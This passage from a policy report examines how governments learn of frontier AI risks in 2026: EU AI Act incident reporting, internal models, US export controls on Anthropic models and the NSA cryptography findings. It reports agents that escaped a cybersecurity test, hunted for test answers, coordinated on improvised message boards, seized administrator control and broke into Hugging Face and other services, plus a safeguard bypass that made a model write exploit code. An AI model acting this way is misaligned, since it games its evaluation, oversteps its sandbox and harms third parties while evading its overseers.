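The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Larch company found the criminals' accounts on 21 May. If the hospitals had been in the EU, its first report would have been due by 26 May, two weeks before it published its review. The report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. The Act requires a company to tell national authorities only "as appropriate", so the hospitals' own government might still have had to wait for the AI Office to pass on the news.

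The chapter also requires a company to have qualified outsiders test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. A company that looks early and finds no suitable evaluator may go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code suggests at least 20 working days of testing for most risks. Companies need the testers' permission to store or analyse what the testers type, a protection Britain had to negotiate for itself. However, the company chooses the testers, and a government has no right to be among them.

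By the time it releases a model, the company must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It may black out parts of the report only if its own country's national security law requires it to. The United States could therefore keep Europeans from seeing an American developer's most worrying findings.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and measures that went well beyond the Act, as TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reported. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the list.

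These companies must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do, but the Code's deadlines do not apply to them. The Act itself requires them to report serious incidents only "without undue delay", and a company's lawyers can argue for weeks about which delays are undue.

### Models that never leave the company

California's law expressly mentions the risks of internal use, but the AI Act does not. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them.

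The provider of a model that goes on sale already has duties that cover the period before release. Under the Code, signatories should assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and continue only if the risk is acceptable. The AI Office can therefore ask how a company's staff used a model in the months before launch. The difficulty is limited to models that a company never sells, or has not decided whether to sell.

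The argument that the Act covers internal use has two steps. First, the Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which is defined to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". A system is a model together with the software that lets it do things, such as an interface or access to files. Second, Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, adds that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Staff can do little with a bare model, so nearly every serious internal use involves a system. On this argument, if engineers in Dublin use an unreleased model to write software, the company has put a system into service in the EU, and the duties on models apply.

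Pistillo adds that the Act might also apply through staff elsewhere, because it covers foreign providers when people in the EU use a system's output. If a system in California generates research and the company's staff in Paris use that research, the Act might apply even though nobody in Europe used the system itself.

Opponents of the view that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market can point to the wording of the EU AI Act. For AI systems, the Act refers to both placing on the market and putting into service, but for models it refers only to placing on the market. An ordinary reader would not say that a company has put a model on the market by showing it to its own employees. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 exempts "purely internal processes"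 that are not essential for providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights.

The Act also has two exemptions for research. The first covers work on a model before the company puts it into service, which is not much of an obstacle because the dispute concerns what happens once staff are using the model. The second covers systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A developer could argue that this includes an AI system that designs new AI systems.

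Pistillo answers that the Act distinguishes scientific research from research that leads to products. He borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which regulates work on scaling up production more strictly than laboratory work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. On this view, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it counts as science, while a system that improves the training of next year's commercial model counts as product development.

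The comparison is clever but shaky, as Pistillo partly acknowledges. Some pure science is enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN, so size is a poor guide. EU data-protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research, which would suit the developers better. But a company would still have to show that research was the system's only purpose, which would be hard if the same model also reviewed contracts or fixed bugs in the company's products.

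Recital 97 also helps the case for coverage, because exempting internal processes that are not essential to a product implies that essential ones can count. Coding would probably count as essential for a company whose models write most of its software. However, recitals can only guide the interpretation of a law and cannot override its articles.

The argument for coverage seems stronger than the argument against it when people in the EU use the system, but it is much weaker for a model that only staff in San Francisco can use. The definition of "putting into service" and the rule on output both depend on something happening in the EU, so a company could avoid both by blocking its European offices from using the model. It would lose some productivity in Dublin and Paris but have a good argument that the EU had no authority over the model. The Commission might then learn of the model only from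 disclosures about its successor, because signatories must describe in general terms how they intend to use other AI models to develop the one they are selling.

Whether the law is read to cover models that companies keep in-house has practical consequences. METR, a group that tests frontier models, reported in May 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Andrš warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

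The gap may also grow if Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models in-house for safety reasons, an option that Axios reported their staff were debating in November 2026. Withholding those models would be a reasonable way to protect customers. But because the law's reach depends on a model being placed on the market, it would also put the developers' most dangerous models outside the clearest part of the Commission's authority. Host countries would then have less control over the models that developers considered too dangerous to sell than over the ones they sold.

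### South Korea, China and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. A foreign company with no address in the country must appoint a *domestic representative* if it had a total turnover of at least 1 trillion won (around €600 million) in the previous year, sales of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day. These thresholds spare small foreign firms the expense, unlike the EU's Article 54.

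The Korean representative sends the science ministry the results of the company's safety work, and the law treats the representative's failures as the company's own. But the maximum fine for not appointing a representative is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer will comply not because of the fine but because it wants to do business in Korea, or because the ministry can order it to stop or correct a violation.

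China controls access to its market much more tightly. Under rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, public services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, had registered 346 services by March 2025. Technical requirements issued in 2024 limited companies that build on someone else's model to registered models. The regulator can get foreign services blocked if they break the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the rules act mainly as a barrier to entry.

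The Chinese rules cover what the public in China can use, and political content is a large part of what officials check. They do not apply to research or internal use that does not serve the public there. Other governments have little reason to rely on China's registration of models from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, because registration is not meant to show that a model is safe for people in other countries.

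Britain has no equivalent law. Before winning the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that month mentioned legislation. Ministers then postponed the bill more than once, and in 2025 they said they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Until a bill passes, companies give the AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily, and they would be most tempted to withdraw it when a model has serious problems.

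### What California and New York collect

The United States, the developers' home country, has no equivalent federal law. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model above the state's computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from internal use of their models.

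A developer has 15 days to tell the office about a *critical safety incident*. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, covering theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if someone is killed or injured, and harm involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. An attack that locked hospital records without hurting anyone might not qualify, so Larch's lawyers may have filed their report out of caution. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about an hour and a half of sales for a company with annual revenue of $6 billion.

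New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. That department took over the work of the banking regulator that John Heimann ran when he kept BCCI out of New York.

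Neither law gives a foreign authority a right to any of this information. California's office may send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments, and the permission does not mention the summaries of internal use. Before sending anything, the office must weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so an official abroad cannot get them through a public records request.

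If the US federal government received an incident report, it could share it with other countries, for instance with Britain under the agreement between the two countries' testing institutes. But no one who handles the report is required to pass it on, whereas the Basel Committee expects a bank's home supervisor to warn the host supervisor. US states have good reasons to be careful, since a report may describe a weakness that criminals could use, and a foreign ministry may leak it. Bank supervisors dealt with the same worry by signing confidentiality agreements, but California's Office of Emergency Services has little experience negotiating these with foreign governments.

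The EU's AI law allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that adequately protect it. A country too small to pass its own AI law could seek such an agreement with the EU, and might then learn about a dangerous American model sooner from Brussels than from California.

The Commission can also ask the developer directly. If it needs a company's Californian filings to assess compliance in Europe, it can request copies under Article 91 and fine the company for refusing. A host country without such a power can read the published frameworks and write to the subsidiary. From 2027 it can also consult California's yearly incident report, in which the Office of Emergency Services must combine the cases and remove identifying details. An official in the Larch country could learn from the report that an incident had occurred,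 but not that it had affected her country's hospitals.

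## June to December 2026: The US government limits foreign access to models and findings

Without a federal law on AI developers, the US government turned to export controls, which let the Commerce Department require a licence before an American company supplies certain technology to foreigners. In June 2026 the department applied them to two Anthropic models. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

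### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. American officials and the British institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

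Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way round them. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the government. Bracy writes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that tense calls followed between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and officials including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

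At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to have a licence, with immediate effect, to supply either model to any other country or to a foreign national anywhere. The requirement also covered *deemed exports*, meaning giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so Anthropic could not let foreigners in the country, including its own employees, use Fable without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

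Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its older models kept running. Customers who had chosen Fable by name could move to Claude Opus 4.8, but those whose software automatically adopts the newest model, like the booking service in the Larch example, had less warning of what might break. Al Carns, a British MP and former minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Few hospitals can have come to depend on it in the three days since its release, but they would have had the same warning if they had been using it for years.

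### Two accounts of the risk

Lutnick's letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The rest of the government's reasoning comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters. One told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) talked about hardening the government's national security apparatus, which could happen within a few weeks. If that was the aim, the controls were meant to give American agencies time to protect their systems, while foreign governments could not use the model to check theirs.

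Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying this standard to everyone would stop all new releases by frontier developers. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

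Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It named three less capable models that could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. One of them was Kimi K2.7, made by Moonshot AI in Beijing, so keeping Fable from Chinese users would not have kept this ability from them. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but nearly 80 security executives and experts made a similar point in an open letter to the government. They added that the order took the best tools away from people who defend computer systems.

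These tests show that the reported bypass was minor, but officials could not be sure of that on 12 June. Fable ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Someone who had found one gap in the safeguards after three days might soon have found a bigger one. But the Commerce Department had its own testers at CAISI, the American testing institute, and according to Anthropic they agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

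Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House of Representatives committee in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he also explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications. Lutnick had instead sent an *"is-informed" letter*, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence and does not require the other departments' approval. Kessler confirmed that no other agency had conducted a review.

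Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had already questioned this procedure on 18 June, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same things, which criteria it would use to lift the restriction, and whether it had skipped a legally required public notice. Foreign governments had the same questions but no committee that they could ask.

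### How the models came back

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies on an approved list, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

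| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public, worldwide | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 approved American institutions |
| 30 June to 1 July | Public, worldwide, with a stricter filter | Approved American institutions; foreign partners still under discussion |

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks in the models, help develop standards for future ones, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. The company promised American officials, but no other government, earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, prompt notice of serious bypasses, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and computing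 power for the government's tests.

Anthropic developed the new filter in close cooperation with the US government. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refuses more legitimate requests during ordinary programming. A programmer at a Portuguese hospital therefore got back a more restrictive Fable on 1 July, after negotiations that did not include Portugal.

The US government also kept a say in which foreigners could use Mythos 5. On 30 June, although the licence requirement was gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), American officials had worried that some partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too closely linked to China. The procedure did not require consulting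 South Korea's government, which might have judged the company differently.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, but only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. Other users, in the US and abroad, had to wait. The government had asked for this limit, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI complied but said that government reviews of this kind were not sustainable.

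The request followed an executive order of 2 June that lets developers voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request almost as an order. A host government could read about Lutnick's letter and protest, but it is harder to protest against a developer's decision to postpone a release, since developers postpone releases for many reasons.

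### Europe waits for Mythos

The European Commission responded to the June order on Sunday 14 June. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission was examining the practical consequences for European users. Its powers over general-purpose models would not take effect for another seven weeks, and they would have been of little use because the AI Act lets the Commission have a model withdrawn from the European market but does not let it make the US government allow a company to sell one there.

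The EU had been seeking access to an earlier version since spring. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the European Central Bank and the euro area's finance ministers learned that the model had found vulnerabilities in systems that European banks and governments use. No European institution could see the findings, according to The Next Web. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice.

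On 29 May the company met Commission officials in San Francisco, and then invited ENISA to use the model. The EU first had to set up secure access, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access yet, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides were still negotiating terms when Lutnick's letter arrived.

Some organisations kept access to the preview after the order. Anthropic had given it to about 200 organisations, including the US government. Several companies told Bloomberg that they could still use it, since it was older than the two models Anthropic had switched off. Only two said so publicly, the American companies Dragos (industrial security) and Cisco (network equipment). Other members of the programme lost access. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* and Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still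 have access after US order* (2026) both name ENISA among them, based on the Bloomberg report. ENISA had no working access in early June, so it probably lost an offer of access rather than an account. Some American companies also restricted access by location themselves. JPMorgan Chase, for example, cut off its staff in Hong Kong.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing the model, five months after Anthropic announced the preview and more than three months after the company agreed in principle to give access. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released only a week earlier, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The export controls lasted 18 days, so they explain only part of the wait for Mythos. Negotiations over security arrangements probably took longer.

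In May the Commission had said that it would ensure access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. It has not said whether those powers led to ENISA receiving the model, or which configuration ENISA received. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a badly configured test and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. This was one of the behaviours ENISA might have looked for, but the public learned of it before ENISA received the model.

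### The cryptography findings

The government next intervened over findings that the companies had produced with their models. On 28 July Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, medical records and private messages secret. Its researchers had found both with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described both openly.

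Other findings stayed secret. From the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA, which breaks codes and protects US government communications, asked them to pause, partly because it feared that China would steal the work. It wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to a New York Times report described in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

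On 2 December the NSA publicly advised organisations to move at once to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

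The companies wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They would move their own systems to the newer cryptographic methods by the middle of 2027 instead of several years later.

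They mention only the US government, and VandeHei names no foreign recipient. The NSA works closely with its counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand and may have told them in confidence, but there is no public evidence that any foreign government knew before the warning of 2 December.

That matters more for cryptography than for an ordinary software flaw. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell the company that makes it, so the company can fix it before they publish. No single company can fix a flaw in the mathematics behind cryptography, so every bank, ministry and hospital that relies on it has to replace it, which can take years. The American government heard of the danger months before other governments. A foreign central bank could not have repaired its systems in that time, but it could have ordered equipment and decided which records to protect first.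 It also has less reason to trust the NSA than to trust a foreign bank supervisor, because the NSA breaks foreign codes and benefits from weaknesses that foreigners have not fixed.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, objected to any slowdown. She called for careful disclosure but argued that research should continue, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it. If American companies stop looking, others may find the same weaknesses and tell no one. Goldwasser also co-founded Duality Technologies, an encryption company, but her reasoning is the standard view in her field.

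The companies cited her in their statement. Her premise that discoveries will not stay in one country is hard to dispute, since two of the companies had found weaknesses independently. It is also a reason to warn other governments sooner, though she was writing about research and not about foreign ministries. If discoveries will spread anyway, keeping the warning in one country protects less over time. The NSA could reply that each additional government told is another place from which someone could steal the details, but a warning can leave out the method, as the one the NSA published did.

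### What the bank supervisors did not plan for

The Basel Committee wrote its rules to deal with home supervisors who did too little, as Luxembourg's did with BCCI. It assumed that home and host supervisors wanted roughly the same thing, a sound bank, and expected each to tell the other promptly about serious problems. If the home supervisor was inadequate, the host was to keep the bank out. This remedy is useless against a home government that is withholding the product, because shutting out the developer would only block the same product.

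Bank supervisors have also taken drastic action, but authorities in several countries acted together to close BCCI. In June 2026, Lutnick did not even have to consult the State Department. He cited American security as his legal ground, and no law or agreement required him to warn the countries whose hospitals and companies used the models, give them reasons, or hear how losing access would harm them.

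VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. A country that relies on American models cannot know what those models were, or whether the objection concerned a danger to everyone or only to the United States. It would want to see the evidence of any danger to everyone. If the objection concerned only the United States, it would want to know that American officials had left dangers to other countries unaddressed.

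There is a good argument for giving a home government this power. Attacks with a widely available model can come from anywhere, and only the home government can reach the developer's servers within hours. If Amazon's bypass had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, Lutnick's letter would have protected hospitals even in countries unaware of the letter. Consulting dozens of governments first would have taken days, and explaining the order publicly might have taught criminals the technique. Despite the secrecy, VandeHei judged the handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive.

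This supports acting quickly, but not restricting access by nationality. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, but the order restricted only foreigners' access to Fable. It led to a worldwide recall only because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. A developer that can do so could comply with the next such letter by cutting off foreigners alone, and American customers would then have no reason to complain on their behalf.

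## July to December 2026: The Hugging Face break-in and Europe's first enforcement

On 8 July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the internet. By 13 July they had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test was internal to OpenAI, so governments abroad could learn of the danger only if OpenAI, Hugging Face or the US authorities told them.

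OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and ran them without the safeguards that its customers get. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents tried to find the test's answers instead of working them out, guessed that Hugging Face might have them, and got in partly by using credentials that people had left exposed online. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's cooperation, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they had improvised and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

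Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release that month, as DW reported. The other, which did most of the work, was a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the same kind of test and decided not to stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded the internal software store they were using as a message board, and engineers found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The engineers closed the gaps and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents found another way out the next day.

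### Who heard, and when

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. On 16 July it published an account of an attack by an AI agent and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

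OpenAI's monitoring tools raised another alarm on 19 July. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced after the attack. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice what its agents had done until after the FBI knew of the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

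| When | Who learned | From whom | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | US law enforcement | Hugging Face | An AI agent of unknown origin had attacked the company |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face | The same |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 20 or 21 July | European Commission | OpenAI | OpenAI had had an incident |
| 21 July | The public, including most governments | OpenAI | OpenAI's models had carried out the attack |

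The link between the two companies depended partly on luck. Hugging Face had the skill to reconstruct the attack and had already published an account of it, so OpenAI knew whom to call. The hospitals in the Larch example had neither the skill nor a published account.

Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). But on 31 July a senior Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before going public (Foo 2026). Anthropic had by then disclosed incidents of its own.

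Both accounts could be accurate. The Commission may not have passed a confidential message on to Parliament. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and published its blog post on 21 July, so the Commission had perhaps a day's notice. That was enough time to prepare an answer for journalists but not to check whether European companies had lost data.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described its work with Hugging Face and the maker of the faulty software, and in an update promised to notify the owners of other affected services. It did not mention telling any government. The section on the initial response in its later technical report names no government either. It is unclear whether Britain, whose AI Security Institute had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, heard about the break-in before the public did. A country with no testing agreement and no AI law most likely found out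 when the public did.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

American state laws may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

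Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably met the conditions on deception and testing, but doubted that it met the one on catastrophic risk, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They also objected to making the duty to report depend on the company first establishing how dangerous an incident was, since officials need the report to find that out. Even a mandatory report would contain little more than the date and a short summary, so a foreign authority that managed to obtain California's file might have learned less from it than from OpenAI's blog post.

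In Europe, whether OpenAI had to report the break-in depended on which model was involved. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argued that the break-in probably fell outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts research before release and focuses on models already on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that OpenAI did have to report this incident, though companies might not have to report future ones.

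The case for a duty to report seems stronger here because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that Sol had been released in Europe, so its provider must secure it and report serious incidents. Küsters's argument would have been much harder to answer if the research model, which did most of the damage, had acted alone. The reporting duty therefore depended on OpenAI having tested a commercial model alongside it.

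OpenAI filed a formal report on the Hugging Face break-in with the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code of Practice's five-day deadline ran out on 25 July, a week before the Commission could take enforcement action.

A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident gives the most time to a company whose warnings do not reach the right people. In May and June, OpenAI's staff saw parts of what the agents were doing, but the company later wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not recognized the significance of the message board. Warnings also failed to reach the right people at the Bank of England, where the head of banking supervision kept the auditors' suspicions about BCCI from the board that advised him.

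### Incidents that nobody reported

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three other organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Commission official who described the advance warnings said his colleagues were in contact with both companies and would see whether to follow up "more formally".

Two more OpenAI incidents became public in September. One involved a German-language wiki in Graz, Austria, which OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this publicly on 5 September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission told Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report. It also reports that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. Euractiv, however, wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident.

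The two accounts may describe the same late or incomplete filing, but the public statements do not settle it. Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, would not say when the report had arrived, but he said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. The wiki the agents had used was inside the EU, yet even its owner could not find out from public sources whether the European supervisor had received a proper report.

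In the other incident, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. Independent security researchers revealed this on 11 September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

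The Act does not say clearly how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI was reading the duty narrowly, since it had reported the worst known incident but not a lesser one. That reading is defensible in law, especially if the agents only fetched public information, but it lets the company decide which of its failures to report officially to the supervisor. The RubyGems incident became public because outsiders had looked into it. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal procedure for reporting them faster.

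### The AI Office from 2 August

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, but the office had few people to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. The first figure probably covers an existing unit, and the second covers recruits to the office as a whole. Even if every recruit joined the unit, it would have 74 people, fewer than the British institute, which has no laws to enforce.

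The office can also call on outsiders. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and national authorities, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the office on testing. The office also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. The channel could matter more than the panel, since an engineer in San Francisco may know about an incident that the company has not reported. But EU law can do little to protect that engineer if the company finds out.

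Sources give different dates for the first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, gives 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September, and Cornelißen gives the end of August. Mätzler is probably right about the first letters, because his firm represents model providers and he quotes the letters' title, "Simple request for information". 1 September may be when the requests became widely known, or when a second batch was sent. Mills and Cornelißen both say that more than 30 companies received a request.

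Regnier said some requests concerned safety and security, especially in the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Most of the letters went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office, so the companies behind the summer's incidents were not the most likely recipients. In mid-September the Commission had still not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a letter.

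Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had noted that providers were waiting to see whether the office would use information requests routinely or save them for exceptional cases. Thirty letters in the first month suggest routine use. That is a sensible start for an office of this size, because a letter takes little work to send and a company that answers falsely risks a fine, though reading thirty sets of answers takes much more work.

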